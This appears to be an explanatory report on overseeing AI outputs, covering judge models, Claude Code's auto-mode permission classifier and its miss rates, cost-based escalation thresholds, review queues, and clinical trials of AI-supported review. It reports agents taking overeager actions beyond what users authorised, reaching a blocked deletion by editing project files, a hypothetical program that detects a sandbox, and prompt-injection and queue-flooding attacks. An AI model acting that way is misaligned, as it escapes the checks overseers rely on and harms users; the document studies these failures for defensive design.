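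Another approach is to ask the model the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. *Functional Entropy* (2026) applies this to program code. A judge model groups the answers that do the same thing, and the spread across groups serves as a measure of uncertainty. This spread is calculated as entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is each group's share of the answers. With ten answers, for example, entropy is 0 if all fall into one group, 1 if they split evenly between two, and about 3.3 if all differ.

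If the judge separates equivalent answers, the system overstates its uncertainty and reviewers get cases they didn't need to see. If the judge merges answers that differ, it hides a real disagreement, for example between paying $40 to a customer's card and giving her $40 in store credit.

Repetition also can't expose a mistake that every answer shares. If nobody has told the assistant about the 60-day return window, it may wrongly refuse a customer on day 45 ten times out of ten, which gives an entropy of 0. Checking for agreement is most useful for catching careless slips, and at ten runs per refund, it takes a lot of compute to use on everything.

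### A separate judge model

The retailer can instead have a second model check the assistant's work. Because the second model did not produce the answer, it may catch errors that the first repeats. But it often lacks the information it needs, which may include what an action would do or what the user has permitted.

Wu and colleagues tested how much the missing facts matter. When their judge model read only the proposed command, 44.1% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm, and it blocked 52.0% of the matching safe tasks. Giving it the whole conversation cut harm to 17.6% but raised false blocks to 61.8%. The extra text made the model block more often without helping it tell dangerous tasks from safe ones.

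The paper's own system, Caper, runs each command in a sealed copy of the workspace, records what changes, and gives the judge a short report. Caper keeps the changes if the judge approves and otherwise restores the earlier state. With the report, 7.8% of dangerous tasks ended in harm and the judge blocked 1.0% of the matched safe tasks. Asking the same model to predict the effects cut harm further, to 3.9%, but 61.8% of the safe tasks were blocked.

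This is good evidence for showing a judge the effects of an action. However, the tests didn't include a program written to detect the sealed copy, which might behave well there and badly afterwards. A retailer could run a refund on a copy of the order record and show the judge the result. It would have to simulate the payment, because Caper can't reverse anything sent outside the sealed copy.

Permission is harder to supply because users often don't state what they permit. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the permission checkers in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old files for a range of work tickets but doesn't say whose files. The agent proposes deleting a colleague's files, and the checker approves. Of 143 actions outside the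 permitted scope, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had looked up.

Stronger models didn't solve this. Codex's checker missed 77 of 84 out-of-scope actions with its usual model and 82 with a stronger one. A plain statement of the permitted scope, such as "only files that belong to Alex", worked much better. Across those 84 actions and 59 from the other two products, miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and the checkers also blocked fewer legitimate actions. Yang and colleagues took the statements from the benchmark's answer key, so they were complete and correct, which a real company's instructions rarely are. Even so, the retailer should write down whether a courier's delay excuses a late return before it pays for a bigger judge model.

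A judge can also rate an action as poorly authorised and still approve it. Codex rates an action's risk and its authorisation separately. In one run with the scope stated, it rated 30 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised but only medium risk, and approved 16 of them, mostly on the grounds that they were small or reversible. A refund checker that worked this way could approve an unauthorised $40 refund because the amount was small.

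### Claude Code's auto mode, step by step

Claude Code originally asked users for permission before running a command or changing a file, and they approved 93% of the requests. In auto mode, a classifier makes most of those decisions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how this mode worked in March 2026.

1. Claude Code allows tools that can't change anything, such as file searches, and actions that match the user's own allow rules. It suspends any allow rule so broad that the agent could use it to run arbitrary code.
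2. It allows edits to files inside the project folder without a check, because version control lets people review them later.
3. Everything else goes to a fast filter, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project. The filter is a language model that gives a one-word answer, and its instructions tell it to block if in doubt.
4. If the filter's answer is to block, the model goes over the same material again and reasons through the case before it answers.
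5. If the answer is still to block, the action doesn't run. The agent receives the reason, along with an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the block.
6. After 3 blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops and asks the user.

This pipeline releases most actions and blocks the ones it denies. It escalates only as a last step, based on the agent's record of blocked attempts rather than the danger of any one action. A similar design for the retailer would let the assistant look up orders freely but would check each payment. A refused payment would go back to the assistant, which might offer an exchange instead, and a clerk would hear about the case only after the third refusal.

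The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't argue for a bad action. It also removes the contents of files and web pages, which may contain hidden instructions from an attacker. Adding this material back made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. Removing the user's messages as well produced the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked things users had plainly asked for. One drawback of the design is that if a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up that ID or invented it.

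### Error rates at each stage

Anthropic measured the pipeline on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions and on two sets of dangerous actions. One set contains 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent went beyond what the user had authorised. The other contains 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| Stage | False positives, real traffic | Misses, 52 overeager actions | Misses, 1,000 artificial data leaks |
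|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Fast filter, then reasoning check | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning check reviews only the actions that the fast filter flagged, so it can't catch anything the filter missed. The published rates imply that it clears about 95% of the false alarms and wrongly releases about 11% of the overeager actions that the filter had stopped. That is probably a good tradeoff for a coding session with hundreds of commands, because the filter alone would block one harmless action in twelve.

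The 17% is a rough figure because it represents about 9 of 52 actions, which is consistent with a true miss rate anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the 52 from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so they exclude dangerous actions that nobody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the shared history. Anthropic advises against replacing careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure with auto mode.

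Outside researchers found far higher miss rates on harder tasks. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, and auto mode missed 81.0% of the out-of-scope actions. Part of the reason is that, under step 2, the classifier never checks edits inside the project, which made up 36.8% of all the actions that changed something. When the usual command for deleting files wasn't available, agents often got the same result by editing a project file. Even when the classifier did check out-of-scope actions, it missed 70.3% of them.

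Yang and colleagues repeated the 128 requests with a later version in November 2026. The classifier blocked 11 of 24 out-of-scope actions (46%) and 19 of 52 legitimate ones (37%), a difference small enough to be chance. It missed the other 13 out-of-scope actions. When the researchers submitted the same 24 actions twice more, it missed 10 one time and 16 the other, so a single verdict on an ambiguous case is partly chance. The tests deliberately leave out information about what the user allows, so these results don't contradict Anthropic's 17%. They do suggest that a company whose staff write vague instructions should expect something worse than 17%.

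### Changes to the classifier since March

By November 2026, Anthropic had replaced the classifier's model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with Sonnet 5, and had moved the check to its own servers for many sessions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes several other additions:

- Hard denials cover acts such as sending code or secrets to an outside party, and nothing the user writes in the conversation can lift them.
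- Before code leaves the machine, the classifier checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted.
- Before a command that could discard unsaved work, the classifier receives a summary of what that work is. This is a small version of Wu and colleagues' remedy, since it supplies a fact about the effect.

A user can lift the softer blocks only by naming the exact action. According to Anthropic, telling the agent to "clean up the repo" doesn't permit it to overwrite shared history, but telling it to "force-push this branch" does.

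The AI safety company Apollo Research tested the classifier with artificial attacks before and after Anthropic strengthened it, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. These results are reasonable evidence of progress against deliberate attacks. The 7% isn't comparable with the earlier 17%, which came from an agent that was trying to help. Anthropic made auto mode the default on most plans in August, partly because the classifier outperformed 1,053 paid testers at spotting dangerous commands.

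Some changes loosened the system. In March the default rules blocked direct uploads to a project's main branch. According to *Permission modes*, Anthropic's current documentation, the rules now allow them, subject to checks on the content. Runs with no user present used to end after 3 blocks in a row or 20 in total. Now the blocked action doesn't run, but the agent carries on. An agent working overnight can therefore keep proposing actions until the run ends, and each one is another chance for the system to miss something it should block.

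### From a score to a verdict

In TokenWall, a small model scores each output for risk and uncertainty and proposes a verdict. That verdict can be final without further review if both scores fall within the ranges set by published cut-offs.

| Proposed verdict | Equivalent response | Risk score | Highest uncertainty allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | Release | 0.20 or less | 0.25 |
| Defer to human | Escalate | 0.55 or more | 0.35 |
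| Block | Block | 0.75 or more | 0.30 |

TokenWall sends unclear cases, and some with a high potential impact, to a larger model. Suppose the small model recommends blocking a message and rates its risk at 0.80. If it rates its own uncertainty at 0.10, TokenWall blocks the message. If it rates its uncertainty at 0.50, the larger model decides, because no person will see the refusal and such an uncertain judgment is a poor reason for one. TokenWall can also rewrite an output, for example by masking a bank account number and sending the rest, but it has no equivalent of a flag.

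Wang and colleagues tested TokenWall on 88 attacks. Eleven succeeded, and TokenWall sent a third of the cases to a person. It let through 37 of 38 harmless cases and sent none to a person. When the small model returned only a verdict, without scores, the share of successful attacks rose from 12.5% to 28.4%. The scores therefore help decide which cases need a second opinion, even though low uncertainty is weak evidence that an output is safe. A company's cut-offs should depend on what errors and reviews cost it.

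AgentTrust's ALLOW verdict releases an action, WARN flags it with a warning but lets it run, BLOCK stops it, and REVIEW passes it to a person or to a second set of rules. If several rules match, the most severe verdict applies. Yang reports that AgentTrust chose the right verdict in 95.0% of 300 test cases. But REVIEW wasn't the right verdict in any of them, so the figure doesn't measure whether AgentTrust escalates the right cases.

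The retailer also has to choose what happens when the checker breaks down. After an internal error, AgentTrust returns a REVIEW and TokenWall blocks. Claude Code denies any action on which it gets no verdict. If the retailer's judge model failed for an hour, about 417 refund decisions would go without a verdict. Escalating them all would create about 14 hours of work at two minutes each, while blocking them would leave 417 customers without an answer. Both are safer than releasing everything unchecked. AgentTrust's default is less cautious when the checker works but finds no matching rule or risk pattern. It then allows the action, even if the action is harmful in a way nobody anticipated.

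### How many marked refunds are really wrong

Suppose the retailer replaces its check, which missed 25% of wrong decisions, with one that misses 10% and has the same 5% false positive rate. The new check marks 180 of the day's 200 wrong decisions and, as before, 490 correct ones, for a total of 670. The share of marked decisions that are wrong rises only from 23% to 27%.

In general, that share is *b*(1 − *m*) / [*b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*f*], where *b* is the share of all outputs that are wrong, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false positive rate. When errors are this rare, *f* matters most. The table shows this by applying the error rates of Claude Code's two stages to the refunds. Those rates come from coding, so the example is only an illustration.

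| Check | Wrong decisions marked | Correct decisions marked | Share of marked decisions that are wrong | Wrong decisions missed | Review time at 2 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New check (10% misses, 5% false positives) | 180 | 490 | 27% | 20 | 22 hours |
| Fast filter alone (6.6%, 8.5%) | 187 | 833 | 18% | 13 | 34 hours |
| Filter and reasoning check (17%, 0.4%) | 166 | 39 | 81% | 34 | 7 hours |

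Adding the reasoning check to the fast filter saves 27 hours of review a day but lets 21 more wrong decisions through. The retailer should accept those extra errors if they are $40 refunds, but probably not if they are account closures.

The share of flagged decisions that are wrong also depends on the assistant's error rate. If that rate fell from 2% to 0.5%, the new check would flag about 45 wrong decisions and 498 correct ones. The check would be as accurate as before, but 11 of every 12 decisions it sent to the reviewer would be correct.

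## Setting thresholds from costs and reviewer time

Suppose the retailer has tested its assistant's confidence scores and found them accurate. It still has to decide whether a refund decision that is 93% likely to be right should go out at once or wait for a clerk to review it. The choice depends on how much a review and a mistake each cost and, if clerks are scarce, on how many cases are already waiting.

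### Chow's rule

The standard answer is Chow's rule, from 1970. In the version given in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2021), a classifier should decline to answer when the probability of its best guess is at most 1 − *c*, where *c* is the cost of declining as a fraction of the cost of a mistake. If declining costs a fifth as much as a mistake, the classifier should answer only when it is more than 80% sure. It answers whether it is 88% or 96% sure, so the retailer can use scores that are inaccurate at the extremes, as long as they put each case on the right side of the cut-off.

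*A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (Soen, 2025) gives a more general rule that allows some mistakes to be worse than others. The model should decline whenever the expected loss from answering is at least as high as the loss from declining. The case can then go to a human expert or another model.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, apply the rule to AI agents. If an agent acts on a decision that has probability *p* of being right, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) times the cost of an error. If it escalates, the company pays for a review instead. Escalating is cheaper when

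*p* < 1 − (review cost ÷ error cost).

If a review costs $2 and an error costs $40, the confidence cut-off for releasing a decision without review is 1 − 2/40, or 95%. The decision with 93% confidence should wait for review, because releasing it costs $2.80 on average (7% of $40) and reviewing it costs $2.

The cut-off rises with the stakes. If a wrong $4,000 refund costs the retailer the full amount, the retailer should release only decisions that are at least 99.95% likely to be right. Checking that a score of 99.95% means one error in 2,000 would take many thousands of past refunds of that size, which the retailer probably doesn't have, so it is simpler to escalate every refund that large. A fixed rule such as "escalate everything above $500" can therefore be a sensible shortcut to the same answer.

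DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also prove that a consistent bias in the confidence scores, in either direction, raises costs. If the assistant's scores are 5 points too high, a 95% cut-off works like a true cut-off of 90%. Decisions that are actually 92% likely to be right then go out without review, at an average cost of $3.20 each instead of $2. The loss per decision is small because these cases are close to the cut-off, but it grows with the bias.

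### How eight models choose between acting and asking

In many agents, the language model itself decides when to ask a person, without using such a formula. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how eight models make that choice, using records of real human decisions. The models predicted whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a Wikipedia comment toxic, or which of two films a viewer would prefer. After each prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or escalate.

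Each case came with a hint about how reliable a simple rule was for similar cases, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loan. By comparing cases with different percentages, the researchers estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time, which they call its implicit threshold.

The thresholds ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. A threshold above 100% means that, according to the line fitted to the model's choices, it would escalate more than half of its predictions even if they were certain to be right. Thresholds did not consistently rise or fall with model size. The larger of two Qwen3.5 models had a threshold 25 percentage points above the smaller one's, while GPT-5-mini's was 38 points below that of the smaller GPT-5-nano.

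Nobody had told the models what errors or reviews cost, so none of these thresholds is wrong in itself. But a company that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini would have moved its threshold from 91% to 53% without changing its instructions. Newer models are now available, so these figures matter less than the advice to measure a model's threshold before relying on it.

The researchers then removed the hints to infer each model's estimate of its own accuracy. If a model escalated as often without a hint as it had with an 85% hint, they put its self-estimate at 85%. The self-estimate was too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case. On average, GPT-5-mini's self-estimate was 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but it was 38 points too low on one type of loan application and 27 points too high on one type of Wikipedia comment. The retailer should therefore check its assistant's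 calibration separately for late returns and damaged goods.

A model's self-confidence didn't predict how readily it escalated either. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest self-estimate, 97%, but escalated more readily than almost any other model.

Next, the researchers tried to correct the thresholds. They told two models that a wrong action was four times as bad as escalating, which makes 75% the right cut-off, and varied how much the models reasoned before choosing. The table gives the share of cases in which each model made the better choice by that measure.

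| Change | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs helped Qwen little unless it was also allowed to reason about them. Even with the best combination, GPT-5-mini chose wrongly about one time in eight.

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples, worked far better when the hint was present. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers showing how to take the accuracy from the hint, calculate the expected cost of acting and compare it with the cost of escalating. The model then chose correctly in almost every test, including the film choices, which it hadn't seen in training. Without the hint, its score fell to about 84%. It made up an accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and calculated correctly from it. At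 the four-to-one cost ratio, where the exact accuracy matters most, it was right only 48–68% of the time.

So the training taught the model a multiplication that a company could do in one line of code, but not how reliable its own predictions were. Estimating that reliability is the hard part, and the retailer has to do it using cases that people have checked.

### Adding a third response and a fallible reviewer

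Chow's rule has two options and, in this form, assumes that the reviewer is always right. But the retailer can also block an output, and its reviewers will miss some errors. The calculation below extends the rule to cover both. It is an illustration with invented costs, not a published result.

Let *q* be the probability that an output is wrong and *d* the reviewers' catch rate. A review costs $2, a wrong output that takes effect costs $40, and withholding a good output costs $10 in complaints and lost custom. The expected costs are:

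- Release: 40*q*
- Escalate: 2 + 40*q*(1 − *d*)
- Block: 10(1 − *q*)

If reviewers catch every error (*d* = 1), escalating always costs $2. Releasing is cheaper when *q* is below 0.05, which matches the earlier 95% cut-off, and blocking is cheaper when *q* is above 0.8. If reviewers miss some errors, the range where escalation is cheapest shrinks at both ends, to values of *q* between 1/(20*d*) and 8/(50 − 40*d*).

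| Catch rate | Release if the chance of error is below | Escalate between | Block above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 5% and 80% | 80% |
| 80% | 6% | 6% and 44% | 44% |
| 50% | 10% | 10% and 27% | 27% |
| 25% or less | 20% | Never the cheapest | 20% |

If reviewers catch 25% of errors, the two ends of the escalation range meet at *q* = 0.2, where all three responses cost $8. If they catch fewer, the retailer would save money by releasing everything less than 20% likely to be wrong and blocking the rest. It therefore needs to measure its reviewers' catch rate before deciding how much to escalate.

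At these costs, the retailer should release the decisions that its new check leaves unmarked, because only 0.2% of them are wrong. Of the 670 decisions the check marks each day, 27% are wrong.

Releasing those 670 would cost $7,200 a day in errors, and blocking them would cost $4,900 in withheld good decisions. If reviewers catch 80% of the errors, escalating costs $2,780, with $1,340 for the reviews and $1,440 for the 36 errors they miss. If they catch only half, escalating costs $4,940, and blocking is slightly cheaper.

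A real retailer won't know its costs exactly, and DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju list fixed, known costs among the limitations of their model. But a rough estimate is enough here, because with an 80% catch rate, escalating the marked decisions is cheapest for any error cost between about $9 and $99.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers never reject good outputs and that corrections cost nothing. The first assumption matters little here. If reviewers who caught every error also rejected 5% of good outputs, escalation would still be cheapest for outputs with a 6% to 79% chance of being wrong. Correction costs matter more for the outputs most likely to be wrong. If each correction took $3 of extra work, the upper limit for escalation would fall from 80% to 62%.

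The formula probably favors blocking too much because it counts a blocked error as costing nothing. If the assistant wrongly refuses a valid claim, blocking the refusal doesn't pay the customer, and somebody still has to handle the claim. The calculation leaves out flags because their cost depends on how much of the damage a reviewer can still undo.

### Choosing cases when reviewers are scarce

At three minutes each, 670 reviews take 33.5 hours a day, slightly more than four people can do in eight-hour shifts. Suppose the retailer has only two reviewers, who can handle 320 cases a day between them. On the figures above, sending them the 320 decisions most likely to be wrong would waste much of their time.

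The value of a review is the money it saves compared with the cheaper automatic response, either releasing or blocking the decision. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of errors. If a decision is 40% likely to be wrong, blocking it costs $6 on average and escalating it costs $5.20, so a review saves 80 cents. If it is 20% likely to be wrong, releasing and blocking both cost $8 and escalating costs $3.60, so a review saves $4.40. The two reviewers should therefore start with decisions that are about 20% likely to be wrong, then move to those with higher and lower probabilities as time allows. The retailer can block the remaining decisions above the reviewed range and release those below it.

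Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, prove a related result for dividing tasks among people and AI models when each can take only a fixed share. The best policy gives each task to the person or model with the highest expected accuracy after subtracting a "shadow price", which is higher for those with scarcer capacity. With one person and one AI model, the person gets the tasks on which their advantage in expected accuracy over the model is largest.

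Reviewers should spend their time on the tasks where they improve accuracy most, which aren't always the tasks the model does worst. Suppose the model is right on 60% of claims about damaged goods and a clerk on 65%, while on late returns the model is right 80% of the time and the clerk 99%. Her time adds 5 points of accuracy on damaged goods and 19 on late returns, so she should take the late returns.

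This comparison distinguishes Chow's rule from "learning to defer", in which a system learns to hand over cases according to how well the machine and the expert are each likely to do. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) describes early versions in which the system learns from a fixed set of past cases with known answers. The retailer would need records of how its clerks perform on each type of claim, which few companies are likely to have.

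### A threshold that moves with the queue

Saketos and colleagues let the threshold depend on how many cases are waiting, which a daily quota ignores. In their model, questions arrive one after another, and a language model answers each with some level of confidence. The system either releases the answer or sends the question to a queue for expert review. It incurs a penalty for each wrong answer it releases, each expert review, and each round a question waits.

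The best policy has the same form as Chow's rule. The system should escalate when the chance that the answer is right falls below

1 − *M*(*b*) ÷ error cost,

where *M*(*b*) is the cost of adding one more case when *b* are already waiting. It includes the review itself and the expected extra delay to later cases. A longer queue raises *M*(*b*) and so lowers the threshold. If the retailer's backlog adds $4 of delay to the $2 review, escalation costs $6 and the cut-off drops from 95% to 85%. The 93% decision that should have waited for a clerk on a quiet morning should now go out.

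In one simulation, an error was penalized eight times as heavily as a review. When experts cleared every case at once, the system used the plain Chow cut-off of 87.5%, and 99.4% of the final answers were right. When experts finished a case in only one round out of five, the average cut-off fell to 27%, and 77% of the final answers were right. The policy was still close to the best available, which suggests that no threshold can make up for a serious shortage of reviewers.

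In a test on medical exam questions with the same slow experts, two methods that ignored the backlog did much worse. They kept the queue full 41% to 56% of the time, and their regret, the extra cost compared with the best possible policy, was more than 200 times that of the best queue-aware method.

When the queue is full, the system in this model can't escalate, so it releases the answer however doubtful it is. A company can hold the output instead. The retailer should hold account closures and $4,000 refunds, because a delay does less harm than a mistake it can't undo. For small refunds, it can automatically release outputs that are less than 20% likely to be wrong and block the others.

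Holding cases until a reviewer is free works for a busy afternoon but not for a permanent shortage of reviewers. If 670 cases arrive every day and two people can review 320 between them, the backlog grows by 350 a day. After a week, 2,450 customers are waiting, and a new case takes more than seven days to reach a reviewer. The retailer then has to hire more reviewers or escalate fewer cases. If it instead releases the cases that reviewers don't have time to check, it will have the least oversight on its busiest days, and a fraudster could create such a day by flooding the queue with odd claims.

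### Learning only from reviewed cases

To set a threshold, the retailer needs to know how often the assistant is right at each level of confidence. It learns this mainly from the cases it escalates, because nobody checks the decisions it releases. It finds out whether the assistant was right about an escalated case only after the case has gone through the review queue.

This can lock in an early mistake. Suppose the assistant is right on 85% of the decisions it marks "fairly sure", below the 95% cut-off. There is a 44% chance that the first five reviews find no error. A system that estimated accuracy from those five reviews alone would put it at 100%, stop escalating such decisions and so get no further reviews to correct the estimate. Each of these decisions would then cost an average of $6 in errors, compared with $2 for a review.

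Saketos and colleagues found this failure in their simulations. In 100 runs on one set of competition mathematics problems, a method that trusted the observed averages had regret ranging from 11 to 10,658. The result depended largely on luck in the early reviews, and the runs that escalated least had the highest regret.

Their own algorithm uses a deliberately low estimate of accuracy, which rises as reviews accumulate. By its formula, over a period of 100,000 cases, reviewers would have to check about 270 cases at one confidence level and find them all correct before the estimate reached 95%. That is less than a day's work for the retailer's two reviewers, but the retailer has to repeat the reviews for every confidence level it wants to use.

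The alternative is to trust the confidence score as it stands, which can lead to much worse decisions. The score was the number of 20 repeated answers that agreed. On the medical questions, when all 20 agreed, one model was right 79% of the time and a smaller one 68%. Trusting the score on these questions led to 20 to 65 times the regret of the study's best method. On mathematics problems the score was more informative, and trusting it sometimes worked about as well as learning from reviews.

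These simulations assume that experts are always right. A real clerk who approves a wrong refund lets the error through and records the refund as correct. The weekly audit of 500 randomly chosen decisions would help with both problems because it includes released decisions and checks reviewed ones again.

### The MASAI trial: rationing radiologists' time

The best large-scale test of these ideas comes from breast-cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this double reading or to a procedure in which an AI system's risk score determined how many radiologists read each scan.

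In the procedure Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, an AI scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans with a score of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. For scores of 8 and above, the system also marked suspicious areas, which the radiologists saw only after reading the scan without them. They were told to recall women in the riskiest 1% for further tests unless the alarm was obviously false. If the AI produced no score, the scan got the standard double reading.

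A radiologist still read every scan and made the final decision. The AI affected how much human attention each scan received and where the radiologists looked.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the workload and the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, including interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round. The interval cancer counts come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

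| Result | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found cancer at a 29% higher rate, with no significant rise in false alarms. Interval cancers were the main outcome, because a procedure that saved readings by missing tumours would produce more of them. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%. The rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. That rules out an increase of more than 20%, but it doesn't show that the AI reduced interval cancers. Lund University's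 headline, "Fewer missed cancer cases", is true of the counts (82 with AI, 93 without), but a difference that small could easily be chance.

The gain in sensitivity is less likely to be due to chance. But most of it comes from the extra cancers found at screening, some of which might never have made the woman ill. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that none of the trial's three main analyses had overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer as an endpoint.

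The interim results on the first 80,000 women show why using one radiologist instead of two for low-scoring scans saved a great deal of time at little risk. Scans with a score of 10 made up 7% of the AI group and contained 208 of its 244 detected cancers. Radiologists found six cancers among the 30,464 women with scores of 1 to 7. At the 50 scans an hour that Lång and colleagues assume, finding each of those six cancers took about 100 hours of reading. Finding each cancer at a score of 10 took about half an hour, even with two readings per scan.

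There is also some evidence that the radiologists weren't just following the score. They were told to recall all but the obvious false alarms in the riskiest group, but they recalled 189 of the 490. Of the women they recalled, 136 had cancer.

The retailer could use a second reviewer in the same selective way. Suppose one reviewer has already checked the 670 marked refunds and missed 36 errors. A second reviewer who caught 80% of those errors would prevent about $1,150 of losses, but the extra reviews would cost $1,340. The second review therefore isn't worth paying for when each mistake costs $40, though it would be well worth it for $4,000 refunds.

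The radiologists in the AI group had risk scores and marked areas to guide them as well as fewer scans to read, so the trial doesn't show that cutting second readings would be safe without that guidance. All the reading took place at one centre, with one AI system and mostly experienced radiologists. Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have nevertheless begun to introduce the method.

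Whoever sets the cut-off will have to recheck it whenever the software changes. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares versions 1.7 and 2.1 of a screening model on past mammograms. Of the cancers found at screening, 87.1% scored 10 with the older version and 93.5% with the newer one. The share of interval cancers scoring 10 hardly changed, at about 45%. If the rule stayed "two readers at score 10", this update would send more of the detectable cancers to two radiologists, but another update could send fewer.

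## Flagging outputs for attention or later review

A flag helps only if someone sees it in time to prevent or undo harm. How much time that person has depends on how the flag reaches them.

### Four kinds of flag

| Kind of flag | Example at the retailer | When a person can still prevent harm |
|---|---|---|
| Passive mark | A yellow dot beside a refund the clerk is preparing | Until she sends it, if she notices the dot |
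| Interrupting warning | A pop-up, "outside the 30-day window", that she must click away | At the click, if she reads it |
| Notice with a cancel window | "This refund goes out in ten minutes", with a cancel button | Until the window closes |
| Log entry | A line in a list that an auditor reads on Friday | Too late for this refund unless someone can reverse it, but in time for later ones |

A passive mark takes no time from a clerk who ignores it, but it is easy to miss. Pop-ups are more noticeable, but people get through them quickly. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites a large health system where pop-ups appeared 53,106 times a month and took up about 71 hours of staff time. That averages less than five seconds each, which is little time to reconsider a prescription.

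A cancel window has to be longer than the time a reviewer needs to see the notice, read the case and decide. If a clerk checks her queue every half hour and the window is ten minutes, she will see about a third of the notices in time. Even a full-time reviewer may be too slow. The retailer's new check marks 670 decisions a day, or about 28 an hour, which at two minutes each would keep one person busy 93% of the time. If the cases arrive at random, the average wait would be about 13 minutes by a standard queueing formula, so many refunds would go out unread. A second reviewer would cut the average wait to less than a minute.

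This design suits outputs that can wait a few minutes but not several hours and that nobody can take back, such as an urgent email to a customer. If the output can wait until somebody is free, escalating it is safer.

Reviewing logs is a slower form of oversight. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors who reviewed an AI learning assistant's chats with 159 statistics students. Each tutor gave feedback on at least five conversations a week. Any misleading explanation had already reached the student by the time a tutor read it, and the tutors' feedback changed the assistant only once in three months. The tutors found the work repetitive and couldn't tell whether it mattered. A filter that let them choose which conversations to read made the work more interesting, but they still couldn't tell whether it mattered.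 This is a small sample from one course, but other auditors would probably feel the same if they never heard what became of their comments.

### Green, yellow and red signals in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, used flags that interrupted clinicians more when the problem looked more serious. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) describes Penda's tool, AI Consult, which checks the work of clinical officers. These clinicians train for three years plus an internship and see patients on their own. This reverses the roles at the retailer, because the software checks a person's decisions.

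Each time the clinician finishes a field in the patient's record, OpenAI's GPT-4o model reads the record so far and returns a colour. Green shows a tick, and yellow shows a bell that she can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that she has to acknowledge before she continues. All three are flags because none of them requires her to change anything.

Penda first considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the next steps and found it awkward to take them back. Early versions raised too many red alerts about incomplete patient histories, so Penda relaxed that standard but kept red alerts for missing vital signs. It added the green tick because clinicians who saw nothing would wait in case an alert was coming.

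For the study, Penda randomly gave half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics access to the tool from 30 January to 18 April 2025. The 57 clinicians with access handled 20,589 visits and the 49 without it handled 18,990. (The paper's headline total is 39,849, but the two groups add up to 39,579.) For clinicians without access, the software ran in "shadow mode", recording its colours without showing them. A panel of 108 doctors, who didn't know which visits had involved the tool, then rated a random sample of 5,666 visits.

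| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult, from March | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 22% to 41% |
| Choice of tests | 10% | 1% to 19% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 7% to 24% |
| Treatment | 13% | 7% to 18% |

In absolute terms, the tool prevented a treatment error in about one visit in 14 and a diagnostic error in about one in 18.

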